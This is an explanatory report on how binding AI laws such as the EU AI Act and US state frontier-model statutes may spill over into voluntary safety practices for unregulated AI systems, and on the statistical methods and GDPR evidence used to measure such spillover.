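# Spillover of mandatory regulation into voluntary AI safety practices

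## What spillover is and which precautions the law now requires

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually require safety measures for some uses and leave the others to firms' judgement. Spillover is the change that such a law causes in those other uses. Researchers have measured it in older fields such as pollution control. It is not yet known whether binding rules for a few AI systems make the others safer, make them less safe or have no effect on them.

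Suppose a firm runs two AI systems. One sorts job applications, and the law requires the firm to test it for bias, document how it works and have a person review its rejections. The other is a chatbot that answers customers' questions about deliveries, and the law requires none of these precautions for it. The firm might run the same tests on the chatbot anyway, because its staff now know how. It might carry on as before. Or it might move testers from the chatbot to the hiring tool to get that ready in time, which would leave the chatbot's customers worse off than they would be without the law.

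### Definitions

A precaution is a step to lower the risk of harm from an AI system, such as testing, documentation, human review, an audit or a label. A regulated use is a system, model or activity for which a law requires a given precaution. Any other use is unregulated for that precaution, even if the same firm also runs regulated uses. The same system can be regulated for one precaution and unregulated for another. For example, a customer-service chatbot is a regulated use for disclosure, because European law requires its makers to let customers know that they are dealing with a machine, but an unregulated use for testing, because the law does not require anyone to test its answers.

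The direct effect of a law is the change it causes in precautions within regulated uses, and spillover is the change it causes within unregulated ones, up or down. Both depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the law. Some invented figures help. Suppose the law demands 400 hours of testing a year for the hiring tool, and the firm's testing hours run like this:

| | Year before the law | Year after, with the law | Same year, had there been no law |
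|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Chatbot | 100 | 150 | 120 |

Measured against the last column, the law's direct effect on the hiring tool is 500 − 300 = 200 hours, and its spillover to the chatbot is 150 − 120 = 30 hours. The first two columns show larger increases, of 300 and 50 hours, but part of that growth would have happened without the law, perhaps because the firm was expanding. The hours in the last column can't be observed, so researchers have to estimate them, usually from a comparison group that the law did not affect.

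The firm also spends 100 more hours testing the hiring tool than the law requires. This is over-compliance, which people confuse with spillover because both are voluntary. Over-compliance happens inside the regulated use, and an inspector could measure it from the firm's records without estimating what the firm would have done without the law. It is weak evidence of the law's influence, because a firm that would have tested for 500 hours anyway also over-complies by 100 hours, even though the law has no direct effect on its testing.

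### Why precautions might spread

The simplest reason for spillover is cost. A firm that must test its hiring tool has already paid for the software, training and document templates, so testing its chatbot the same way costs little more. If both products run on the same underlying model, a test of that model applies to both.

Sometimes a firm cannot separate the two uses at all. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that this is true of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have adopted closely similar rules, and developers will run the same models there as in the rest of the country, so the three states have in effect set a national standard. Developers would also find it hard to leave these states, which lawmakers estimate make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty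 2026, Capitol News Illinois). The argument is convincing for precautions that change the model itself, but weaker for filings with a state office, which a developer can make in one state and skip in the next.

How far required work spills over also depends on what kind of work it is. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems into 87 separate requirements, which four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted. Only a minority address a risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most oblige the firm to set up a process or produce a document. A firm with a risk-management procedure can put any product through it. But a procedure does not necessarily make a chatbot safer, and the most technical checks, such as whether the training data represent the people who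 apply for jobs, carry over least.

A law can also make a voluntary precaution easier by permitting it. A firm may need data on its users' ethnicity to learn whether its chatbot serves some ethnic groups worse than others, but European data-protection law tightly restricts the processing of such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, extended an exception that already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for bias checks. The exception now covers other AI systems under the same strict conditions, but it creates no duty to run the checks.

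Expectations about future law give firms a second motive. Adding tests and records to a finished system costs more than building them in, so a firm that expects the legislature to regulate chatbots in three years has reason to start now. Existing laws support this expectation. The AI Act, in the text the Council of the European Union published on its adoption, requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the list of high-risk uses needs amending. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's law on frontier models, includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies may one day need legislation too, and an instruction to a state department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who falls under the law. Firms near a legal boundary have an even stronger incentive, because in the EU a provider that labels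 a high-risk system as something milder to escape the rules faces a fine on top of the duty to comply.

However, changes to the law can discourage firms from preparing early. The July 2026 amendment postponed the EU's high-risk duties by a year or more. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, and being a safety component is one of the ways a system can be classified as high-risk. A firm that had hurried to prepare learned that waiting would have been cheaper, and may wait next time.

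Negligence law gives firms a third motive, at least in theory. In a negligence case, a judge asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable firm would take. Suppose the chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, and the customer's lawyer shows that the firm knew how to test, because it had tested its hiring tool thoroughly, but never tested the chatbot. The judge could treat the statutory standard as a measure of ordinary care even though the statute does not cover chatbots. The firm's lawyers would reply that the legislature chose to leave chatbots out, but a cautious firm would test both systems to avoid the argument. How much weight firms actually give this risk is unknown.

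Contracts are a more tangible channel for spillover. A business that uses a supplier's model in a regulated product needs information from the supplier to comply, and the AI Act requires the two to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. A supplier that has written the documents for one customer can give them to all the others with almost no extra work. Companies the law doesn't cover can ask for the same terms. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for emerging safety and reporting obligations.

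Under the same article of the AI Act, a customer who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one legally becomes its provider, and the original provider must cooperate and hand over documentation. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change the system into a high-risk one. Some suppliers will find it easier to add this restriction than to prepare the documentation.

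Finally, a law gives more influence to people inside a firm who already wanted more safety work. They can cite its deadlines and fines when they compete for money and staff with colleagues who have products to ship. Once a testing team exists, it can also test the chatbot. Some laws protect safety staff directly. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, California requires frontier developers to give risk-management staff a way to report anonymously to company leaders, and forbids retaliation against them. But this protection covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the law, so an engineer who thinks the chatbot gives sloppy answers can use the law only as a general argument for safety work.

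### Four kinds of substitution

Substitution occurs when a precaution replaces effort that the same party or another party would otherwise have made, so total effort rises less than it seems to, or falls. In cases relevant to AI, it takes four forms, which can occur together.

A precaution is called additional if the firm would not have taken it without the law. In the table above, a firm that would have tested its hiring tool for 500 hours without any law complies fully, but the law has no effect on its testing. Many of the precautions that frontier AI laws require may not be additional either. The California legislature found that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers. These documents state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills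 by a Washington think tank, observes that the heavier state proposals failed and that the ones that became law mirror industry practice. For example, a duty to hire outside evaluators was removed from both the California and the New York bills before they became law. If legislatures mostly pass what leading firms already do, we should expect the laws to have small direct effects on those firms.

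A law that only copies what firms already do voluntarily may still prevent them from abandoning the practice later, when competition tightens. The California legislature also acted because some developers' reports were inconsistent and insufficient, and the same law could change those firms' practices considerably.

Effort can also move inside the firm, from unregulated to regulated uses. Suppose the firm cannot hire more testers before the deadline, so the hiring tool gets its 500 hours while the chatbot's share falls to 40. The direct effect is still 200 hours, but the spillover is 40 − 120 = −80, so the law adds 120 hours in all. How likely this is depends mostly on whether the safety budget is fixed. Over a few months it nearly always is, because people who can test AI systems are scarce, but over several years a firm can hire more. If most of the required work consists of processes and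 documents, as Schnitzer and colleagues found for the EU's high-risk rules, it may also take hours away from actual testing, even of the regulated system.

A law that binds one party can also change the precautions that others take. AI products usually involve several parties: an upstream firm makes a general-purpose model, a downstream firm adapts it into a product, and a deployer uses the product in its own work. When a law requires the model's maker to test for dangerous behaviour, the downstream firm may assume that safety has been dealt with and cut its own checks. A law that binds the downstream firm can tempt the upstream firm to do the same. Users can also become less careful, for instance when labels on some AI-generated images lead them to trust every image without one. One party's precautions rarely replace another's. For example, a delivery firm that uses a model cannot retrain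 it, and the model's maker has never seen the delivery firm's database.

The fourth kind is political. A voluntary pledge can take the place of a law if it makes legislators or officials see less need to require precautions. The pledge may then raise precautions above today's level but still leave them lower than a law would have. Recent American policy may be an example. CSIS recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and that the White House then briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release. The June order created only a voluntary scheme, in which participating companies give the government early access. It is hard to establish whether the companies' willingness to cooperate caused that choice, since the administration already opposed most AI regulation.

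### What binds in December 2026

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright. High-risk systems are either on a list of uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and the allocation of public benefits, or act as safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, check data, keep documentation and build in human oversight. Another tier carries only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or marking AI-generated content. The remaining systems carry almost no duties, though every provider and deployer of AI must take some measures to help its staff understand it. Separate rules cover makers of general-purpose models, with safety duties for the most powerful models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply.

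The Act takes effect in stages, and the July 2026 amendment changed the dates of several. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated article. The current calendar, including the American state laws, is as follows.

| Date | Law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | EU AI Act | First bans; staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties of general-purpose model makers |
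| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Transparency duties; fines on general-purpose model makers |
| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act | Marking of AI content by generators already on the market; ban on AI sexual images of real people without their consent |
| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Duties close to California's |
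| 1 January 2027 | Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statements, whistleblower protection |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act | High-risk duties for uses on the list, including hiring |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks and independent audits |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act | High-risk duties for AI in products |

EU lawmakers said they postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's note, stresses that the postponement did not affect the transparency duties. So in Europe the chatbot in the example is already subject to a binding duty, while the hiring tool will not come under the high-risk rules for another year. Until then, those rules can cause spillover only through firms that prepare early. Many hiring tools will stay exempt even after that, because a system already on the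 market on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, as are further units of the same type and model. That gives providers a reason to release systems before that date and change them little afterwards.

Fines are large enough to explain why companies might shift effort towards regulated uses. A company that breaches the main high-risk or transparency duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. For small firms, the lower figure applies. Makers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% or €15 million.

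Article 95 is the part of the Act meant to encourage spillover directly, and no fine enforces it. It requires the EU's AI Office and the member states to encourage codes of conduct under which firms voluntarily apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems outside the high-risk tier. Individual firms or trade associations may write the codes, alone or with civil society groups and academics. Other codes, open to all AI systems, are to have clear objectives and indicators for matters such as energy use, accessibility and the effect on vulnerable people. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165*, building ordinary systems to the high-risk standard may lead to a larger uptake of trustworthy AI.

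The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate how well these voluntary codes work, by August 2028 and every three years after that. Because of the postponement, the duties for hiring tools and the rest of the list will have applied for only eight months when the first evaluation is due, and those for products will have just begun.

California's SB 53 covers a much narrower group. Most of its duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines run up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also has a mild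 counterpart to Article 95, under which developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act covers the same developers and risks, but requires a more detailed framework and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Illinois has the same time limit and also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit as a new obligation with no analogue in the other two states, and puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor will check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and issued the reports that the Illinois Act requires. METR points out that the Act does not direct the auditor to judge whether the models are safe. Developers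 with less than $500 million in revenue will not need an audit, and neither will companies that build their chatbots on somebody else's model.

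## How spillover and substitution are measured

This section uses an invented example. A country passes a law that requires firms to audit their hiring tools for bias. Researchers follow 100 other AI tools in that country, such as chatbots and sales forecasters, that the law does not cover. Firms audited 20 of these tools in the year before the law and 35 in the year after it. The researchers want to know how many of the 35 audits happened because of the law.

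Spillover is a difference between two averages:

Spillover = (average precaution in unregulated uses with the law) − (average precaution in the same uses, in the same year, without the law)

Each tool in the example either gets an audit or does not, so each average is the share of tools audited, and spillover equals 35 in 100 minus an unknown number in 100. Vaccine researchers use the same subtraction. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* defines the indirect effect of vaccination by comparing unvaccinated people in two populations, one where some others got the vaccine and one where nobody did.

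Measuring spillover requires an estimate of the counterfactual, or what firms would have done without the law. Nobody can observe this because the law did pass. Every policy study has this problem, but spillover makes it worse. Researchers usually estimate a law's direct effect by comparing the firms it covers with firms it doesn't, but spillover may have changed the firms it doesn't cover. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) makes the general point that if a policy can affect everyone, the data from after it starts contain no one who shows what would have happened without it.

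### Before-and-after comparison

The easiest estimate of the unknown number is last year's figure. It gives a spillover of 35 − 20 = 15 audits, assuming firms would have kept auditing 20 tools a year.

This assumption is hard to accept for AI, because the technology and its use are changing so fast. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns of the problem in India, where the main provisions of a new data-protection law take effect in 2026 and 2027, while generative AI is spreading through Indian firms. If firms take more precautions in those years, the cause may be the law or their growing use of AI.

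Researchers can allow for a trend that was already under way. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) did this for the EU's data-protection law in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, because they could not easily find a valid control group. Researchers can also set a limit on how much the figure could have changed without the law, an approach that Mealli and Viviens formalise. If firms audited 15 more tools after the law, and the number would have risen or fallen by at most 10 without it, the spillover is between 5 and 25 tools. Researchers can also report the breaking point, which is 15 here, because if firms would have audited 15 more tools anyway, the law caused none of the increase.

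### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the law, audits would have changed as much as they did in a comparison group, instead of not changing at all. Suppose the researchers also follow 100 similar tools in a country without the law, where audits rose from 20 to 30 over the same two years. They subtract that rise of 10 from the rise of 15 in the country with the law and get a spillover of 5 audits. This assumes that firms there would have audited 30 tools without the law.

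This comparison works only if audits in the two countries would have risen equally without the law, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can check whether audits in the two countries moved together in earlier years. Even if they did, something else may have happened in one country when the law started, such as a chatbot scandal that frightened firms into testing.

If the 100 tools in each country are a sample from a larger market, the difference between 35 and 30 could also be due to chance. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 1,400 tools in each country for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Samples that large are possible for ordinary AI products but not for the precautions of frontier developers, because there are only a handful of those developers.

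The example compares unregulated tools in one country with unregulated tools in another. *Three's a crowd* (2026) formalizes this kind of comparison. It divides people into those a policy targets and those it does not, both in the country with the policy and in a "placebo" country without it. The spillover appears among the untargeted people in the first country.

Many studies instead compare regulated and unregulated units in the same place, which is reasonable for estimating a direct effect if there is no spillover. Mealli and Viviens prove that with spillover and parallel trends, the result is the effect on the regulated units minus the effect on the unregulated ones. A result of zero could mean that the law did nothing or raised precautions equally in both groups. A positive result could even come from a law that lowered precautions in both groups, but more in the unregulated one.

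In the first section's table, the hiring tool's testing hours rose by 300 and the chatbot's by 50, so the method gives 250. The direct effect was only 200 hours, and the spillover was 30. Even with parallel trends, the method would have given 170, because it subtracts the spillover from the direct effect. But without any law, the hiring tool's hours would still have grown by 80 more than the chatbot's, which raises the figure to 250.

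Mealli and Viviens apply their result to the economists David Card and Alan Krueger's famous study of the minimum wage. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept its minimum the same. Card and Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border before the rise and seven to eight months after. Average employment per restaurant, in full-time equivalents, went from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. Subtracting Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's gives 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 workers per restaurant, which Card and Krueger interpreted as jobs created by the higher wage.

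Most of that figure comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. If some Pennsylvania workers crossed the border for better pay, New Jersey's law may have caused part of the fall, in which case Pennsylvania does not show what would have happened without the law. If employment would have stayed level in both states without the law, then the law added 0.59 workers per restaurant in New Jersey and removed 2.16 in Pennsylvania. Ruling this out requires assuming that Pennsylvania's restaurants would have lost roughly a tenth of their staff within a year anyway. The data do not show which explanation is right.

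### Comparison at a legal threshold

Some laws apply only above a size threshold, such as California's thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in revenue. Researchers can then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above the threshold with firms just below it. A firm with revenue of $501 million should be much like one with $499 million, so if it takes many more precautions, the law is the likely cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes using this method in India once the government has named the classes of larger data handlers that must meet extra duties.

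The design fails if firms can choose their side of the line precisely. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) found this in Colombian public procurement, where contracts pile up at the legal cutoffs. The cutoffs change every year with the minimum wage, and the pile moves with them while the piles at round numbers stay where they are, so a preference for round numbers could explain only some of the pattern. Contracts did not pile up at the previous or following year's cutoff. An AI developer cannot easily fine-tune its revenue, but it can stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations. A developer careful enough to do that probably differs in other ways from one that goes over.

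Even without manipulation, the comparison is a poor way to find spillover. If firms below the line take more precautions because they expect to cross it soon, the gap between the two sides shrinks and the comparison understates the law's effect. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, show how much of an effect such a comparison can miss. They reanalysed a 2015 experiment in Malawi in which some pupils could win about $9.70, a considerable sum there, by finishing in the top 15% of an exam. A randomly drawn control group was not offered the prize.

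Pupils just above the cutoff, who got the money, did better in the following grade than pupils just below it. But the offer of money lowered later scores by more than twice as much as receiving it raised them, so the programme did harm overall. A target that most pupils could not reach may have discouraged them. Comparing pupils on either side of the cutoff could not reveal the offer's effect, because both groups had received the same offer. Imai and colleagues could measure it only because the control group had no cutoff, and they also had to make an assumption about how pupils' ranks would carry over from one set of rules to the other. For a law that binds a whole country, researchers would need a similar group of firms that no threshold applies to.

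### Random assignment

Randomly choosing which firms a law covers would make covered and uncovered firms alike on average at the start, but it wouldn't prevent spillover. If half the firms in a city had to audit their tools, the other half might copy them or lose their best auditors to them. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) describes a case in which benefits reach the control group and bring the measured difference to zero, so a researcher who ignored the spillover would conclude that the programme did nothing.

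*Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes a better design, the two-stage randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign each community a vaccination level, which can be zero, then randomly choose whom to vaccinate to reach that level. They can measure spillover by comparing unvaccinated people in highly vaccinated communities with people in communities where nobody was vaccinated. This works as long as vaccinating people in one community doesn't affect people in another. With AI audits, the groups could be cities or trade associations, but a company that sells one chatbot nationwide belongs to all of them.

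Legislatures rarely choose at random which firms a law covers, so experiments usually test one part of a rule among firms it already covers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants must pay a private auditor to measure their emissions every year. The experiment included all 473 plants in two regions that had to use such auditors. For a random half of them, the auditor was assigned at random and paid a flat fee from a common fund. Independent technicians then repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The experiment can show how the design of an audit changes what auditors and plants do, but it cannot show spillover because it did not include plants outside the audit scheme.

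### Public documents and surveys

Researchers who cannot see inside firms often score what the firms publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades major AI companies on how much they disclose. Their average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Attributing the rise to the approach of the EU's AI Act would also require explaining why scores fell in 2025, when the Act's duties for model makers had begun.

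Scores also depend on how much work companies put into reporting. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and dealt more closely with the Index's researchers scored considerably higher. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than other companies, but signing is voluntary, and companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

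The same caution applies to documents that mention a law by name. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched the public pages of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for references to the AI Act. They point out that developers may mention the Act without complying with it, or comply without mentioning it. They collected the pages at a single point in time, so their figures can't show whether anything changed when the Act's duties began.

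Public documents are especially weak evidence about spillover because firms have the least reason to publish anything about tools the law doesn't cover. A firm may test an unregulated chatbot carefully and publish nothing about it. Or, once it has a template for reports, it may start publishing chatbot tests that it had been running for years, and a researcher who scores the reports will count old work as new.

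Surveys and interviews can reveal this hidden work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of people who do such work in companies, reports that they often cite regulation to get funding for it. They cite both laws in force, such as data-protection law, and upcoming laws, including the AI Act. This supports the idea that a law gives leverage to staff who already wanted more safety work. But a manager who cites a law to persuade the finance department to fund testing may repeat that reason to an interviewer, and the department might have funded the testing anyway. Surveys are more useful when they ask how many tools a firm tested in a given year, and for how many hours, than when they ask why it tested them.

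### When the law reaches the comparison group

The estimate of 5 audits assumes that the law has no effect abroad, which is doubtful for AI. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, describe how an African company to which the Act does not clearly apply can still face its requirements through a European customer's procurement questionnaires, audit clauses and warranties. They worked from legal texts, other documents and business scenarios in four countries, so they show how the Act can affect firms abroad but not how many it affects.

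If customers' contracts caused 4 of the 10 additional audits abroad in the invented example, audits there would have risen by only 6 without the law. The researchers should have expected 26 audits at home rather than 30, so the spillover is 9 rather than 5.

*Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) analyses this bias for policies that affect places just beyond the boundary where they apply. If the effect fades with distance, researchers can leave out the nearby places and compare with remote ones. For AI, the distance that matters is commercial, so the best comparison group would be firms that neither sell to the regulated market nor buy from it, though these may also be the least similar to the firms under study. If researchers can't find a suitable group but are confident that the law raised precautions abroad as well as at home, they can still treat 5 as a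 minimum.

### Early action and unclear coverage

Firms often react to a law before it takes effect. Suppose the legislature had announced the hiring law two years ahead, and 6 of the 20 audits in the year before it took effect were early responses. Without the law, there would have been 14 audits that year and, with the same rise of 10 as abroad, 24 the next. The spillover is then 35 − 24 = 11, more than double the estimate of 5, because the early audits raised the starting point.

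Early action can also make an estimated effect too large. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) reexamines the American programme that added prescription drugs to public health insurance for older people. The government announced the programme two years before it began, and some people may have put off buying medicine until the insurance would pay. That would have lowered spending before the programme began and made its effect look too large.

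Researchers cannot simply use the earlier years to correct for this. If audits at home were already rising faster than abroad before the law began, firms may have been preparing for it, or the two countries may have been on different trends. Fenaroli shows that these two explanations look the same in the data. The proposed remedy is to calculate how much of each would overturn the result. When a law's announcement date is known, the time between announcement and start helps to show how much early action is realistic. For the drug programme, the finding that spending rose held as long as the difference in trends afterwards was no larger than the largest difference before.

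For the AI Act, this period is long and irregular because legislators postponed the high-risk duties partway through. Some firms may have started preparing, stopped, and started again.

Firms may also be unsure whether a law covers them. Peukert and colleagues note that European data-protection law left many companies outside the EU unsure whether it applied to them. A firm that wrongly believes a law covers its chatbot may audit the chatbot. That audit is spillover by definition, but the firm may stop auditing as soon as a regulator explains the rule.

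Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a regulated model as unregulated. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a developer on Hugging Face who declared a model exempt from the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models because its training had used too little computing power. The threshold the developer used comes from non-binding guidelines, and the Act's definition sets no such limit. Even if a model falls outside those rules, other duties may apply, depending on its use. A researcher who accepted the developer's claim would list the model as unregulated and might record a breach of the law as an absence of spillover.

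Because the estimates are small, misclassifying a few tools can change the result. If 5 of the 100 "other" tools in the example also ranked job applicants, and their owners audited them only because the law required it, the apparent spillover of 5 audits would be entirely a direct effect of the law. Firms can also change which tools are in the group. If they withdraw unaudited chatbots, the share of audited tools rises without any additional audits.

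### Telling spillover from substitution

Suppose the researchers record how long each audit took as well as counting audits. Before the law, an audit took 40 hours. Afterwards, the country's few auditors are busy with hiring tools and spend only 25 hours on an audit of any other tool. In the country without the law, an audit still takes 40 hours.

| The 100 other tools | Audits | Hours per audit | Total hours |
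|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the law | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Year after, with the law | 35 | 25 | 875 |
| Same year, expected without the law | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |

The law caused 5 more audits but 325 fewer hours of auditing. The 5 additional audits added 125 hours, but the other 30 were each 15 hours shorter than they would have been without the law, a loss of 450 hours. Researchers would therefore find spillover if they counted audits and substitution if they counted hours. They could still miss the substitution if they only compared total hours in the two years, because the total rose from 800 to 875, although it would have reached 1,200 without the law.

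A shorter audit may be just as good, however, if the auditors learned from the hiring tools how to find the same faults in less time. So researchers also need to measure results, such as how many faults an independent tester finds in the tools after the audit.

In the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues sent technicians to repeat the measurements of auditors working under the ordinary system, in which each plant chooses and pays its auditor. They found that 29% of these audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors had presumably not taken them. A count of audits would still have included these false reports as precautions. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the researchers' own pollution measurements showed that the plants polluted less.

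Counting hours has a similar weakness, since some hours go into work that does little for safety. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which practitioners ranked legal requirements by impact and effort. They rated disclosure to users, human oversight and performance monitoring as high in impact. They gave low impact ratings to the technical documentation and formal risk management that mainly serve auditors and regulators, although these took substantial effort. The ranking reflects what developers value, and regulators need documents to check anything. But if a law leads a developer to replace 300 hours of testing with 300 hours of paperwork, a researcher who records only total hours will see no change.

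Researchers also have to look at everyone whose effort the law could change. The 325 missing hours may have gone into hiring tools. If the law raised auditing of those tools by 500 hours, total auditing in the country rose by 175 hours, but if the increase was only 200 hours, the total fell by 125. The maker of the underlying model may respond too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a minimum safety level for downstream products can lead the upstream provider to invest more, though an overly strict rule may drive it out of the market. A survey of downstream firms alone would miss both responses. A better study would sample products and collect figures on each from the maker of the underlying model, the firm that built the product and the business that uses it.

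The last check is to compare when each practice began with the law's timeline. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) distinguishes the decision to adopt a policy from the moment it takes effect. For spillover, the decision is usually the better starting point because firms can respond from then on. If a firm was already auditing its chatbot before anyone proposed the law, the law did not start the practice, though it may be a reason the firm continues it. If the audits began after the decision but before the law took effect, the firm may have been acting in anticipation of the law, and researchers need to check whether similar firms abroad began at the same time.

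Postponing a law, as the EU did in July 2026, also helps researchers detect spillover. Firms that audited unregulated tools for their own reasons had no cause to stop. So if many EU firms paused those audits that summer while firms elsewhere continued, the approaching law had probably been motivating the audits.

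## European rules applied outside Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has the best-measured spillover of any digital law. It took effect on 25 May 2018. Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal ground, such as consent, to collect data about a person, and may collect only what it needs. People can ask to see their data or have it deleted. A firm that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Maximum fines under the older national laws ranged from €12,000 to €600,000.

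The GDPR binds any firm established in the EU, wherever its customers are. It also binds firms elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, whatever their citizenship, or monitor their behaviour there. The law does not apply when both the firm and the customer are outside the EU, so a Chicago bakery that sells cakes online to people in Chicago is exempt, even if some of its customers are French. Any change that the GDPR caused to the bakery's website is spillover.

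### Third parties on websites

Web pages usually load material from other companies, such as adverts, videos and tools that count visitors. These third parties receive the visitor's internet address, and some leave a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the browser later. Under the GDPR, a website can be liable for what its third parties do with personal data, so a cautious owner would use fewer of them.

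Roughly every two weeks, Peukert and colleagues counted the third-party domains that 110,706 websites contacted, from 12 months before the law took effect to 6 months after. The average site contacted 15.6 third-party domains, 6.7 of which set cookies.

To find the sites outside the law's reach, the researchers used evidence of where each site's owner and audience were. They counted the owner as European if the company had its headquarters in the EU or had registered the domain from there. They counted the audience as European if the site's address ended in an EU country's code, such as .de, if the site used an official EU language other than English, or if it appeared in the traffic rankings of at least one EU country. The remaining 68,567 sites, 62% of the sample, met none of these criteria. For each group, the researchers fitted one trend before the law and another after it, and measured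 the jump between the two.

| Website's owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in third parties | Change in third parties that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row shows the spillover. The estimate is precise, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.0% to 2.4%, but the effect is small, at one fewer third party for every three websites. Where both owner and audience were European, the reduction was slightly more than one per website.

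The effect was also brief. The number of third parties had been rising for years, and after the drop it soon began rising again in all four groups. By mid-November 2018, sites outside the law contacted far more third parties than they had just before it took effect. Cookies are a better measure of tracking, and by that measure the regulated sites changed for longer. The number of third parties setting cookies on those sites stopped rising and stayed lower, while on the unregulated sites it was back at its earlier level by October. It then fell in all four groups, around the time that Safari and Firefox began to block such cookies.

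Peukert and colleagues are careful about attributing the drop to the law because they had no control group, but several checks support that reading. Websites did not start to change when the EU adopted the law in 2016, two years before it took effect. Piracy sites, whose operators are unlikely to care about data protection, showed no significant change in 2018, so a general shift in web technology is an unlikely cause. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had misused Facebook data, broke in March 2018 and reduced requests to Facebook, but the fall in May was much larger.

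Some of the 68,567 sites may not have been outside the law. An American shop with an English-language .com site and a few dozen customers in Ireland would probably not appear in any European traffic ranking, yet the GDPR may bind it. Peukert and colleagues tried dozens of other ways to sort the sites and always found a fall, but outward signs such as language and traffic don't always reveal such customers. Some of the 2.2% fall may therefore be a direct effect of the law. Some may also come from third parties, since an advertising company that changes its own systems can affect thousands of websites without their owners doing anything.

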